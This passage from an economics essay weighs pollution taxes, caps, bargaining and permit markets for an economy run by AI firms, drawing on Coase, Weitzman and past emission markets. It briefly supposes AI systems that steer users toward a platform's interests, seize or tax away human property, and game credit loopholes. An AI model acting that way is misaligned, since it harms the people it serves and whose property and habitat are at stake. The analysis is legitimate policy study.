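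*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, supports the basic economics of bargaining through AI agents, which could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance with very little effort. Agents also have no reason to hurry and can run many negotiations at once. But this ease causes congestion. When AI lets people apply for jobs with almost no effort, employers get more applications than they can handle, and firms' agents could overwhelm a town with proposals in the same way. The paper leaves open the overall effect on welfare. It also sets aside AI that is far more capable than people, the case in which the inhabitants would be most outmatched.

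The inhabitants' agents may not be as good as the firm's. Krier expects agents to become cheap enough for everyone, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests that governments pay for basic ones. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure. If an agent bargains better with more computing power, people will spend more when the stakes are higher, although the returns to extra computing should diminish. A firm with 100 at stake could spend 20 on the negotiation, twice everything the inhabitants own. They also warn that agents supplied by a platform may steer users towards the platform's interests. People whose only agents run on AI-run firms' systems would have good reason to worry about this.

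Speed does not solve the waiting problem either. An agent that serves its owner faithfully would stay out because the other 999 residents are going to buy the filter. Agents might still do better than people. Each resident's agent could sign a pledge to buy the filter only if all 1,000 signed. Staying out would gain nothing if the agents kept the pledge, but after one refusal the other 999 residents would still want the filter, so everyone expects them to buy it anyway. Software that could not break the pledge would solve this, if all the residents trusted it.

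When residents hold the right and a firm wants to buy it, a resident may demand a fortune to agree. Krier proposes pooling the residents' claims. Each resident privately states a minimum price, and the software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, so anyone who exaggerates risks losing the deal. This is a sensible design for a disputed building, but it would not help in the water example, where the inhabitants would rightly refuse any price.

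Krier concedes that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because the farmer needs cash now. Krier also accepts that who starts with which right is a collective choice that agents cannot make for people, and that the state has to enforce the deals. Some risks cannot have a price, so the state must forbid them. Krier's examples are nuclear weapons that anyone could make and engineered pathogens, but the permanent loss of a region's water or a habitable climate seems to belong on the same list, at least for the people who live there. On Krier's reasoning, people should set the limits by law and leave agents to bargain within them. Agents would still have plenty to decide, such as which trucks may use the street.

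### Bargains with whoever holds power

Enforcement raises a harder problem than cost. The economist Daron Acemoglu asked in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why rulers and citizens do not bargain their way to good policies. If a ruler's policy costs the citizens more than it earns him, they could pay him to drop it and everyone would gain. But he can take the money and keep the policy, because no court stands above him. He cannot convincingly promise not to use a power he will still have.

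Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested this in a laboratory in *The Political Coase Theorem*. Results improved as players became more able to make binding promises, even when one side could bind itself more than the other. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in politics, because the participants played a game whose rules the researchers enforced.

The mechanism applies to firms once people have little leverage over them. If the inhabitants who own 200 pay the firm 150 to leave the water alone, and nobody can enforce the deal, the firm takes the money and starts the process anyway. If the inhabitants expect this, they offer nothing despite having the money, and the firm ruins the water even though both sides could have gained from a deal.

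Krier calls Acemoglu's problem "a tricky challenge" and answers that cheating becomes politically riskier when agents record every deal in public, and that AI can audit officials and watch for corruption. This should help where voters can punish a government, as in a democracy that still owns or controls its firms. It helps less where the government depends on the firms for revenue, and hardly at all where no one can punish the government.

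Reputation could replace some of the missing enforcement, since other firms might refuse to deal with one that breaks its contracts. But this would protect people only if those firms saw a broken promise to people as a sign that they would be cheated too. A firm that always pays its suppliers and cheats only villagers could keep all of its trading partners.

### Could people's wealth keep up?

If people owned shares in the AI-run economy, they might never be as poor as the inhabitants with 10. Suppose they start with 200 and have not yet made a deal. If the firm's gain from polluting grows by 30% a year and their wealth by 10%, the firm can outbid them after

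ln(2) / ln(1.3 / 1.1) ≈ 4.1 years

If they own a broad slice of the economy that also grows at 30%, and they don't spend the money, they stay twice as rich as they need to be.

Optimists think this would be fairly easy. People can buy funds that track the stock market, or scarce things such as gold, and become richer as the economy grows without producing anything themselves. Taxes on land might rise, but probably more slowly than share prices. The optimists also doubt that AI systems would simply take what people own, because a group that seized human property would set a precedent that another group could later use against it. Secure property benefits all of them when nobody knows who will be powerful next and everyone gains from trade and investment. Human societies, for example, let the Amish keep their farms.

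Pessimists doubt that the rules would survive a change in who does the work. They argue that if eight trillion AI systems produced everything and eight billion people produced nothing, the systems would gain by taxing land, or even physical matter, until people could not afford to live. A flat has room for several hundred racks of servers, and to keep it, its owner would have to match what the servers could earn. In the pessimists' view, young workers today do not vote to seize pensioners' savings because they expect to be old themselves, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise. Only the last of these reasons could restrain AI systems, and it might not, because they may be very good at organising.

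The disagreement is about whether AI systems would see an attack on human property as a threat to their own. The pessimists have some support from history. Settlers in North America took land from Native nations for centuries while keeping property fairly secure among themselves, because they treated Native people as a separate group and most settlers never expected to be treated the same way. AI systems could distinguish themselves from people even more easily. The optimists have a stronger case where people and AI systems own things jointly, since it is hard to seize a person's share of a company without worrying the other shareholders.

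Even if property stays secure, ownership is uneven. Most people own no shares, and high average wealth doesn't help a region whose inhabitants own little. Shares would help most if they carried votes that managers still obeyed, because owners who drink the water could then tell the firm to stop taking or polluting it. Without that control, people would be buying the water back from companies they partly own.

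### Deals that leave people out

Bargaining should work best between AI-run firms, because each has money and something the others want, and their agents can negotiate in seconds. Some of those deals will protect people by accident. Suppose a chemical plant would gain 100 by fouling a river, and a chip factory downstream would lose 150. The factory will pay the plant to stop if the plant holds the right to pollute, and will refuse to sell that right if the factory holds it. Either way the river stays clean, and the people who drink from it benefit even though they took no part in the bargaining.

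Then someone invents a purifier that the factory can install for 30. The firms now do better if the plant fouls the river and the factory cleans its own intake, since that leaves them 70 to share. The inhabitants can offer at most 10 to stop the deal. This can happen even if nobody wishes the inhabitants harm or knows they are there.

The four governments on the Rhine did something similar when they revised their agreement in 1991. They moved a quarter of the money from reducing the mine's pollution to purifying water in the Netherlands, because purification had become economical. The Dutch government was a party to that agreement and the purified water was for Dutch people, whereas in the deal between the plant and the factory it goes to the chips.

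## Choosing between a tax and a cap when harm has a threshold

Once a government has chosen a physical quantity to control, it can tax each unit or cap the total and let firms trade permits. Both give the same result if the government knows what it costs firms to clean up. If it is wrong about those costs, a tax can lead to more or less damage than intended, while a cap fixes the total but can make permits more or less expensive than expected. Near a threshold, the extra damage under a tax can make a place uninhabitable.

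### Setting the tax

The paper mill's tax was easy to set because every tonne did the same $150 of damage. More often, the damage from each tonne grows with the total. Suppose the factories along a river would release 100 tonnes of waste a year if nobody stopped them. The last tonne released does $2 of damage for every tonne in the total, so if they release 60 tonnes, the 60th does $120. Firms also run out of easy ways to cut waste, so the last tonne they cut costs $3 for every tonne cut. With *x* tonnes released, cutting is worthwhile until

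2*x* = 3(100 − *x*)

This gives *x* = 60, where both sides equal $120. A regulator who knows these figures sets the Pigouvian tax at $120 a tonne. Firms then cut every tonne they can cut for less than that and pay the tax on the 60 tonnes they still release.

Instead of setting a tax, the regulator could issue 60 permits. Firms would have to cut 40 tonnes, the last of which would cost $120, so a permit would sell for $120 and the river would be as clean as under the tax. Under either rule the cheapest cuts happen first, because a firm that can cut a tonne for $50 would do so rather than pay $120. Montgomery proved in 1972 that the two rules are equivalent, as Martin Weitzman (2018) recounts in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*.

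*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) argues that a regulator needs the same information about costs and damage to find the right tax as to find the right cap, though some economists prefer taxes because they think a tax requires less. The equivalence depends on each unit doing at least as much harm as the one before, which was not true in the valley that the plants had emptied.

### When the regulator misjudges the cost

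Suppose each tonne costs $30 more to cut than the regulator expected. Under the tax, firms stop after cutting 30 tonnes and release 70. Under the cap, they still release 60, and the permit price rises to $150. The best amount to release would have been 66 tonnes, so the tax allowed too much and the cap too little. Releasing the ten extra tonnes under the tax saves firms $1,350 and does $1,300 of damage, so the tax does better by $50.

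Weitzman worked out the general rule. Call the error in the regulator's cost estimate *e*, and let the cost of the last tonne rise by *c* with each tonne cut. Under a tax, firms cut *e*/*c* tonnes fewer than planned. On each of those tonnes they save, on average, *e*/2 more than the tax. If the harm of the last tonne rises by *b* with each tonne released, the extra tonnes do, on average, *be*/2*c* more harm than the tax. Multiplying the difference by the number of tonnes and averaging over all the possible errors gives

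Δ = σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

Here Δ is the average advantage of the tax over the cap, in money, and σ² is the average squared error. In the river example, *b* is 2, *c* is 3, and errors of $30 in either direction make σ² 900. The formula then gives 900 × 1 / 18 = 50, as before.

A tax is better when the cost of cleaning up each extra tonne rises more steeply than the harm from each extra tonne, and a cap is better when the harm rises more steeply. If the harm of the last tonne rose by $12 a tonne instead of $2, starting from the same $120, the cap would be better by $450. At a threshold this rate of increase, *b*, is very large, which favours a cap. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If an official offered airlines a price for each flight, too few planes might come, and people would die.

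Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it affects the tax and the cap equally, unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs.

A tax can also fail badly when *c* is close to zero. If AI-run firms cleaned up with identical robot-built machines, each tonne might cost about as much to remove as the one before, and a tax slightly below that cost would lead firms to remove almost nothing. When many firms use unrelated technologies, the regulator's errors about their costs partly cancel out, which favours a tax. But Weitzman expected the costs of firms with similar technology to move together, and AI-run firms that buy from the same few model developers and robot makers would probably have similar technology.

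### A limit on heat

Suppose governments limit waste heat to 510 terawatts, which is enough on its own to reach the climate boundary, and severe damage begins abruptly at that level. In reality, damage probably doesn't jump at exactly that figure. Without a limit, firms would release 1,000 terawatts. The regulator aims for 450 to leave a margin.

The last terawatt cut costs *k* billion dollars a year times the total number of terawatts cut. The regulator expects *k* to be 1. If so, the last of 550 terawatts cut would cost $550 billion a year, so the regulator sets the tax at $550 billion a year per terawatt, or about six cents a kilowatt-hour.

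| | Heat under the tax | Heat under the cap | Permit price under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs are as expected (*k* = 1) | 450 terawatts | 450 terawatts | $550 billion |
| Costs are 20% higher (*k* = 1.2) | 542 terawatts | 450 terawatts | $660 billion |
| Uncontrolled heat doubles to 2,000 (*k* = 1) | 1,450 terawatts | 450 terawatts | $1,550 billion |

If cutting heat costs 20% more than the regulator expected, the tax will not keep heat within the limit. Firms cut until the last terawatt costs as much as the tax, so they would cut only 550 / 1.2 ≈ 458 terawatts. To be safe, the regulator could set a tax of $735 billion per terawatt, which would keep heat within the 510-terawatt limit even if *k* were 1.5. But if *k* turned out to be 1, firms would cut heat to 265 terawatts and pay for 185 terawatts of cuts beyond the target.

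Growth is a bigger problem than errors in estimating costs. Even if *k* is exactly 1, a 6% rise in uncontrolled heat uses up the margin. That would take about two and a half years at 2.3% growth, but only a month if energy use doubled every year. The figure of 1,450 terawatts after a doubling may be too high, because twice as many plants could offer twice as many cheap ways to cut heat. Then *k* would fall to 0.5 and firms would release 900 terawatts, still far over the limit.

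Weitzman noted that the choice between a tax and a cap would not matter if regulators could adjust either one continually and firms responded at once. AI could help a regulator revise a tax every day, but an existing reactor will probably keep running as long as its income covers fuel and the tax. Governments may also be reluctant to revise the tax. If heat rises from 450 to 1,450 terawatts under an unchanged tax, tax revenue more than triples, so a state that depends on AI-run firms for its budget would profit from leaving the rate alone.

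A cap stays at the same level if the government does nothing. Its weakness is that firms gain more by cheating as the permit price rises.

### How much the choice matters

Unlike waste heat, carbon dioxide accumulates. One year's emissions are a small part of what is already in the air, so the last tonne of the year does almost as much harm as the first. That makes *b* very small and favours a tax. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that the tax's advantage over a cap was almost five times the cap's entire benefit. They found taxes generally better when the best policy was to cut emissions by less than about 40%, unless the stock of pollution was less than twenty times the yearly flow or benefits and costs diverged by more than 10% a year.

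Today's carbon dioxide fits neither exception well, but emissions in an AI-run economy might. If emissions doubled every year, the stock would soon be only about twice the yearly flow.

Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested whether the risk of a catastrophe would reverse the case for a tax. His computer model of the world economy and climate covers more than a thousand possible futures, with different growth rates, cleanup costs and sensitivity to carbon dioxide. The share of output that warming destroys depends on

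(*T* / 3)^*d*

where *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius and *d* sets how abruptly the damage arrives. Three degrees costs about 1.3% of output whatever the value of *d*. Six degrees costs 4.9% if *d* is 2, about 45% if *d* is 6, and nearly everything if *d* is 12. For each value, Pizer looked for the best tax and the best cap over fifty years, and assumed that emissions would then drop to a low level at no cost.

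When *d* was 2, the best tax was worth $138 billion and the best cap $20 billion. They were equally good when *d* was about 6. When *d* was 12, the best cap was worth over $600 billion more than the best tax, but this was only about 2% of the gain, since each policy was worth more than $34 trillion. The cap was never more than 10% better than the tax at any value Pizer tried.

Pizer gives two reasons. The first is that almost all of the gain comes from avoiding the catastrophe, which a high enough tax also does. The best tax rises from $35 to more than $500 per tonne of carbon when *d* is 12, compared with about $8 to $30 when *d* is 2. The second is that a cap, like a tax, does not control the temperature directly. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of carbon causes, so either policy has to be stricter than most futures require to be safe in the worst ones.

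These results are good evidence that a strong tax beats no policy, but weaker evidence for using a tax in an AI-run economy. The growth shocks in Pizer's model are small, and he admits that in reality there may be no tax high enough to guarantee safety. A regulator who thought energy use might double in a year would need a much higher tax than an ordinary forecast would suggest. The 10% figure also compares the best possible tax with the best possible cap, so it is weak evidence about a tax that a government set ten years ago and has not changed since.

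### When nobody knows where the threshold is

A cap has its biggest advantage over a tax when the regulator knows where the threshold is. Suppose instead that scientists know only that disaster begins somewhere between 300 and 700 terawatts, with every level equally likely. Each extra terawatt in that range adds the same 1-in-400 chance of disaster. If the disaster would cost $400 trillion, each extra terawatt does $1 trillion of expected harm, so *b* is zero and a tax of $1 trillion per terawatt is the better choice.

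Pizer makes the same argument about the climate. If the dangerous temperature might lie anywhere between three degrees below the pre-industrial level and nine degrees above it, damage averaged over the possibilities rises gradually instead of jumping. He left this uncertainty out of his simulations and placed the threshold at three degrees, which favours the cap.

This argument works only if people would accept some sum of money in exchange for the disaster. People who would refuse any sum for their region's only water supply would not accept the 1-in-400 chance of losing it that comes with each extra terawatt. If they want to avoid the risk altogether, they should cap heat at 300 terawatts, the bottom of the range. Local thresholds are often easier to find than global ones. Engineers can measure how much water a town needs from its river, and a cap on what firms take can guarantee that much.

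### Lasting surprises and unknown costs

*Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger, 2018) challenges the case for taxing carbon even where harm rises gently. Its argument depends on new technology lasting. Suppose pollution accumulates, each tonne does $120 of harm, and firms plan to cut 40 tonnes. A new method makes each tonne $30 cheaper to cut. Under a $120 tax, firms cut 50 tonnes. But the new method will also reduce future pollution, so a tonne released today will add to a smaller pile and do less harm, perhaps $100. The best amount to cut is then about 43 tonnes, and a cap that keeps cuts at 40 is closer to it than the tax is. With these straight-line costs, the cap does better whenever the harm per tonne falls by more than half as much as the cost of cutting a tonne.

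The same thing happens in reverse. If AI makes dirty production more profitable, cutting it costs firms more, and a tax lets emissions rise just when future pollution is growing and each tonne matters more. The effect is stronger when technology spreads slowly, as it usually does, because a new method then changes future costs more than today's. If AI-run firms copied one another's methods within weeks, that extra effect would disappear. In Karp and Traeger's model, taxes did better for some plausible values and caps for others, and the least certain value was the speed at which technology spreads.

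*Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) questions whether anyone knows enough to use Weitzman's formula, which requires probabilities for different levels of cost. A lead author of the relevant Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change chapter told Hill that there were no established results on how steeply cleanup costs rise. Hill therefore compares policies by their worst cases. By that measure, if scientists can only put bounds on the costs, the best cap is never worse than the best tax, and it is strictly better if they know nothing about the steepness except that costs rise.

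This supports caps on grounds of cost rather than safety. In Hill's worst case for the tax, cuts become unexpectedly cheap beyond a certain point and firms clean up more than is worthwhile, which wastes money but does not harm the people breathing the air. The conclusion also depends on judging policies by their worst cases. Where good probabilities exist, Hill's result is closer to Weitzman's.

The danger in the heat example comes from growth and from higher-than-expected costs, and a cap handles both better than a tax. So where people know a threshold they must not cross, the case for a cap holds without Hill's argument.

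### Combining the two

A regulator can also combine a tax with a cap. Weitzman (2018) traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Roberts and Spence, and points out that the best combination is at least as good as a pure tax or a pure cap, since each is a special case of a combination. One common design adds a price floor and a price ceiling to a permit market. The government doesn't let permits sell below the floor, and sells extra ones if the price reaches the ceiling.

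In the heat example, suppose the regulator issues 450 permits, with a price floor of $400 billion and a price ceiling of $600 billion. If cuts turn out to be cheap and *k* is 0.5, firms cut 800 terawatts and release only 200, compared with 450 under a plain cap. If *k* is 1.2, firms buy 50 extra permits at the ceiling and release 500 terawatts, which is still within the limit.

But if uncontrolled heat doubles to 2,000 terawatts, the same price ceiling lets firms release 1,400. An unlimited supply of extra permits turns the cap back into a tax. The regulator can prevent this by selling no more than 60 extra permits, so that heat never passes 510 terawatts. The price would then jump to $1,490 billion if uncontrolled heat doubled, and firms would bear that risk. For a dangerous threshold, this seems the best of these designs because it keeps the price fairly stable in ordinary years and still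 enforces the limit in extraordinary ones.

Permits that firms can save for later years or borrow from future ones also make prices steadier. In Weitzman's two-period model, however, either a fixed tax or a fixed cap always does better, and the cap is best where harm rises more steeply than costs. Near a threshold, borrowing could be disastrous. Firms might release 600 terawatts this year and promise to release only 300 next year, but the damage would already have happened. In a fast-growing AI-run economy, the government might also have less power next year to enforce that promise.

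### What proposals to tax AI would tax

Politicians and researchers have proposed many taxes on AI, mostly to raise money or protect workers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys proposed taxes on capital income, wealth, robots, AI chips and tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that the American senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to make large AI companies hand over shares to a public fund, and that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports that the investor Mark Cuban and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow have both proposed taxing tokens.

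A tax protects habitability only if firms can lower their bill by doing less damage.

| What the tax falls on | Would firms pay less if they did less physical damage? |
|---|---|
| Tokens | No; they would pay less by using fewer tokens |
| Computing operations | Only loosely, and only for damage from data centres |
| Robots, chips and other capital | No; a clean factory and a dirty one of the same value pay the same |
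| Profits or shares | No |
| Data centres' electricity | Partly; coal power and wind power cost the same, and other industries pay nothing |
| Data centres' water | Yes for the water they use, if the rate is higher in dry regions |
| Emissions, heat or water use by any firm | Yes |

Tokens are a poor measure of harm. An AI-run steelworks might use few tokens and a lot of coal. A fixed charge per token would also go out of date quickly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites an estimate that token prices have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a charge equal to 10% of the price would be twenty times the price a year later. The token tax in *Position* avoids this because it is a percentage of the bill, but it covers only sales to final customers, not sales between businesses. AI-run firms in the production web trade mostly with one another, so the tax would miss nearly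 all of the damaging activity.

*Position* objects to taxing computing operations because a company that halved the operations behind each answer would halve its tax while replacing just as many workers. If the aim is to limit physical harm, this is closer to an advantage, since fewer operations usually mean less electricity. But the tax would still not cover factories, mines and farms.

Electricity and water are better things to tax, and Faivre and Cen point out that utilities already measure both. The main difficulties they see are that firms can move their data centres to places with lower taxes, and that it is hard to separate the electricity used by AI from that used by other computing. A government that wants to protect air, water and the climate can avoid the second difficulty by charging every firm for the damage it does, whether people or AI systems run it. It would then not need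 a legal definition of an AI company, which firms could escape by splitting up or relabelling their work.

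## Running a permit market: what past programmes needed to work

A government that chooses a cap has to run a market in permits. It sets the total, hands out the permits, records what each firm emits, lets firms trade, collects a permit for every tonne at the end of the year, and penalises firms that have too few. Governments have done this with human firms for more than thirty years. Some programmes kept emissions under the cap at low cost and others failed, mostly for practical reasons that a government could check before relying on a cap to restrain AI-run firms.

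### The American sulphur market, step by step

In 1990 the US Congress created a permit market for sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reviews its first two decades. From 1995 the market covered the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 it capped the combined emissions of about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuelled ones in the mainland United States, at 8.95 million US tons (of 907 kilograms) a year. That was half of what they had released in 1980. Nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different caps, so officials picked a figure near the point where they expected further cuts to become much more expensive.

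The government gave the permits away. Selling them would have raised money, but the power companies would have fought the law. Giving permits away didn't change how many there were, so Congress could use them to win support without allowing more sulphur emissions. Instruments measured each unit's emissions continuously.

Suppose two power stations each release 10,000 tons a year and receive 6,000 permits. One can cut its emissions for $150 a ton by buying cleaner coal, and the other needs equipment that costs $500 a ton. If each cut 4,000 tons, they would spend $2.6 million in total. Instead, the first cuts 8,000 tons and sells its 4,000 spare permits to the second for $250 each. Emissions fall by the same amount, the cuts cost $1.2 million, and both companies are better off. Schmalensee and Stavins report that the real market saved between 15% and 90% compared with various rules that would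 have prescribed how companies cut emissions.

At the end of each year, companies handed over one permit for every ton they had emitted. The fine for a shortfall was $2,000 a ton, and compliance was nearly 100%. Permit prices passed $1,200 in 2005, but buying a permit was still cheaper than paying the fine. A company that fell short also had the missing tons deducted from its permits for the next year. Without that rule, the fine would have worked like the price ceiling in the heat example, and any company willing to pay $2,000 a ton could have ignored the cap.

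Power stations' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the stations generated 25% more electricity from coal. The 2004 total was still 14% above the cap, which was legal because companies had cut emissions early and saved their spare permits. Emissions fell to 8.95 million tons in 2007 and 5.1 million in 2010. Saving permits did no harm here, since the early cuts had already spared people some pollution. But a regulator trying to keep pollution below a threshold would have to limit how many saved permits firms could use in any one year.

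Some of this success was luck. After the government stopped setting railway freight rates around 1980, the cost of moving low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half. About a third of the early cuts would have happened without the permit market. Of the first 263 units, 52% complied mainly by switching to lower-sulphur coal, and only about 10% installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke.

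The benefits also differed from what Congress expected. It wanted to save lakes and forests, which recovered slowly, but more than 95% of the benefit was better health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in. Estimates of the total benefit range from $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

### How the American market ended

With benefits that large, the cap should have been much tighter. The 1990 law gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to lower it, and a bill to lower it died in 2005. The agency then issued a rule that required companies in many eastern states to hand over three permits for each ton instead of one. North Carolina, other states and several power companies sued. The states argued that the law obliged each state to stop pollution that kept its neighbours from meeting air-quality standards, and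 that unlimited trading across state borders could not guarantee this.

In July 2008 a federal court struck down the rule, and the price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The replacement rule set a limit for each state and allowed little trading between states. Companies had to meet the state limits anyway, so they no longer needed the national permits, which sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction.

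The air did not get dirtier, because the government still had the power to impose the state limits. A government with less power might have lost the market and had nothing to replace it with. A cap for AI-run firms should therefore start with a rule for tightening it when scientists learn the harm is worse than they thought.

### Europe's carbon market

The European Union's market opened in 2005 and covers carbon dioxide from more than 12,000 power stations and factories. Few countries had good records of what their factories emitted, and they issued too many permits. The price climbed above €30, then halved in April 2006 when evidence emerged that firms had more permits than they needed. Firms could not save these permits for the second trading period, which began in 2008, and the permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007.

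Even so, the market seems to have reduced firms' emissions. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared French manufacturers in the market with similar firms outside it. The firms in the market cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 14% in the first period and 16% in the second, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. They did not import more of their materials or buy more electricity instead of burning fuel, so they had probably not moved the pollution elsewhere. They had mostly invested in cleaner equipment. Colmer and colleagues suggest that this equipment is expensive to install but cheaper to run, so a carbon price can push a firm to make an investment that recovers much of its cost.

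The market cut emissions even though its first-period permits became worthless, probably because firms were planning for the second period, whose permits kept trading at €15 to €20. The French result may not hold everywhere, since similar studies found cuts in Norway but none in Germany, and in Lithuania only emissions per unit of output fell.

The 2008 recession left firms with spare permits again, and the price fell to between €8 and €15. Since 2019 the EU has moved some of the surplus into a reserve whenever too many permits go unused. In 2024 installations in the market emitted about 1,033 million tonnes, almost 50% less than in 2005 (Agence Europe, *Emissions from energy and industry sectors have fallen by 50% since 2005*, 2025). Emissions fell by about another 2% in 2025 (The Brussels Times, *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind*, 2026). The 2030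 target is a cut of 62%.

The cap is only part of the reason emissions fell. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, says German industrial emissions fell by 5.5% in 2025 largely because the economy was weak. Cheaper wind and solar power also helped cut emissions.

The EU is considering a looser cap. The cap now falls each year by 4.3% of a fixed historical total, and by 4.4% from 2028. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing this to 3.7% a year for 2031–2035 and 1.7% for 2036–2040, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). If these percentages refer to the same historical total, the cap would fall by 27% of that total over the decade instead of 44%. The proposal would also give firms free permits for longer and halve the rate at which the reserve absorbs surplus permits. A leaked compromise from November goes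 further on free permits and would allow carbon credits from abroad, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reports.

The Commission says the reform would ease the pressure on industry and still meet the EU's 2040 climate target. That may be true, but European governments own or can close nearly every plant in the market, and they are still under pressure to relax the cap. They would find it harder to resist AI-run firms that supplied most of their revenue. The market already brings in a lot of money, with permit auctions raising €43.2 billion in 2025, 11% more than the year before (Silva 2026, *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%*).

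### How much carbon prices cut emissions

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. They found that 17 of these policies clearly cut emissions, by between 5% and 21% compared with what would have happened otherwise. The average cut was 10.4%. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the range to 4% to 15% and the average to 6.8%.

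The EU market cut emissions by 7.3%. China's regional trial markets cut them by 13.1%, although their permits cost only about $3 to $8 a tonne, compared with $20 in Europe. Chinese factories may have had more cheap cuts left to make. Across all the programmes, neither the price level nor the choice between a tax and a cap explained why some worked better than others, so local circumstances seem to matter more.

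These figures describe the early years of each programme, when prices were low. They are also small next to the growth that an AI-run economy might bring. If output and emissions doubled every year, a 10.4% cut would disappear after

ln(1 / 0.896) / ln(2) ≈ 0.16 years

or about two months. A fixed cap would not lose ground in this way, but no government has yet held one against growth like that.

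### Fishing quotas

Permits can also limit what firms take from nature. In many fisheries, scientists recommend a total catch for the year, and each fisher owns a share of it that they can sell. This stops the race between boats in the open-access example, since nobody can take another fisher's share.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, examined records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below 10% of its highest recorded level. By 2003, 27% of fisheries without catch shares had collapsed, about twice the rate among the 121 that had them. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted catch shares in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed. But the 121 fisheries were mostly in rich, well-governed countries, and matching them with similar fisheries can only partly correct for this.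 Timothy Essington's 2010 comparison of North American fisheries found that catch shares made catches and fish stocks steadier from year to year but not larger on average.

Owning a share also gives a fisher a reason to want plenty of fish in ten years. Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, showed in *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973) that this reason can disappear. Suppose a fish stock would sell for $100 million if it were all caught now, or could yield $10 million of fish a year forever. If the last fish are not much harder to catch, an owner who can earn 30% elsewhere does better to catch every fish now, invest the money and earn $30 million a year. AI-run firms in a fast-growing economy would often have such opportunities. The legal limit on the total catch would still protect the fish, but the owners would want the government to raise it.

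### Three ways that markets went wrong

Los Angeles opened a market called RECLAIM in 1994, mainly for nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. For the first several years the cap was higher than actual emissions, so permits were cheap and firms put off buying cleaner equipment. The cap then fell to the level of actual emissions just as California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001 forced the local gas-fired power stations to run much harder. Permits were valid for only one year, so firms had none saved from earlier years. The average price rose from about $4,000 a ton in 1999 to about $45,000 in 2000, and emissions went over the cap. In 2001 the regulator took the power stations out of the market and charged them $15,000 a ton instead.

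Rapid growth could produce the same squeeze much sooner. If a cap starts 30% above current emissions, firms growing at 2.3% a year take more than eleven years to reach it, long enough to build cleaner plants. Firms that double every year reach it in four and a half months. A scrubber for a coal-fired power station takes two years or more to build, although robots might shorten that.

The second failure came from credits, which firms earn by reducing pollution in places that have no cap. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and over a century a tonne of it warms the planet as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under a United Nations programme, factories in developing countries, mostly in China and India, earned credits for destroying it, and firms in Europe could use those credits in place of permits. A factory that made three tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant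 earned 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant. At €10 a credit, those were worth €3,510, while burning the gas from that tonne cost well under €100.

Michael Wara estimated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more refrigerant than anyone needed, and to make it in ways that produced more waste. The programme limited which factories and how much waste could qualify, but this only partly solved the problem. Schneider and Kollmuss found in 2015 that factories in Russia, where a similar programme had dropped its limits, raised their waste gas to record levels once they could earn credits for it. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. An AI system with the goal of maximising profit would probably find such a loophole quickly, and the designers of a credit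 scheme for AI-run firms would have to assume this.

European permits also attracted thieves. In 2008 and 2009, traders bought permits free of value added tax from another EU country, resold them at home with the tax added, then kept the tax and disappeared before the tax office asked for it. On a €15 permit in France, the tax was €2.94. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the loss at about €5 billion and estimated that in some countries up to 90% of trading was fraudulent. In January 2011, hackers stole permits worth about €30 million from national registries, and the Commission suspended trades for immediate delivery across the EU.

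Both crimes left the number of permits unchanged, so firms could not emit more. The losses fell on taxpayers and the owners of the stolen permits. The crimes worked because permits can change hands in seconds and several countries had let almost anyone open an account. Such crimes would be even easier for software agents that can set up and abandon companies. A permit market for AI-run firms could avoid much of the trouble by allowing only operators of registered plants to hold permits, though having fewer traders would make prices more volatile.

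### Permits that grow with output

China has the world's largest carbon market. It began with power stations in 2021, added steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and now covers about eight billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than 60% of the country's total. It mostly works without a fixed limit on total emissions. Each plant receives free permits equal to its output multiplied by a standard amount of carbon dioxide per unit. If the standard for steel were two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, a steelworks that made ten million tonnes would receive 20 million permits, and doubling its production would bring it 40 million.

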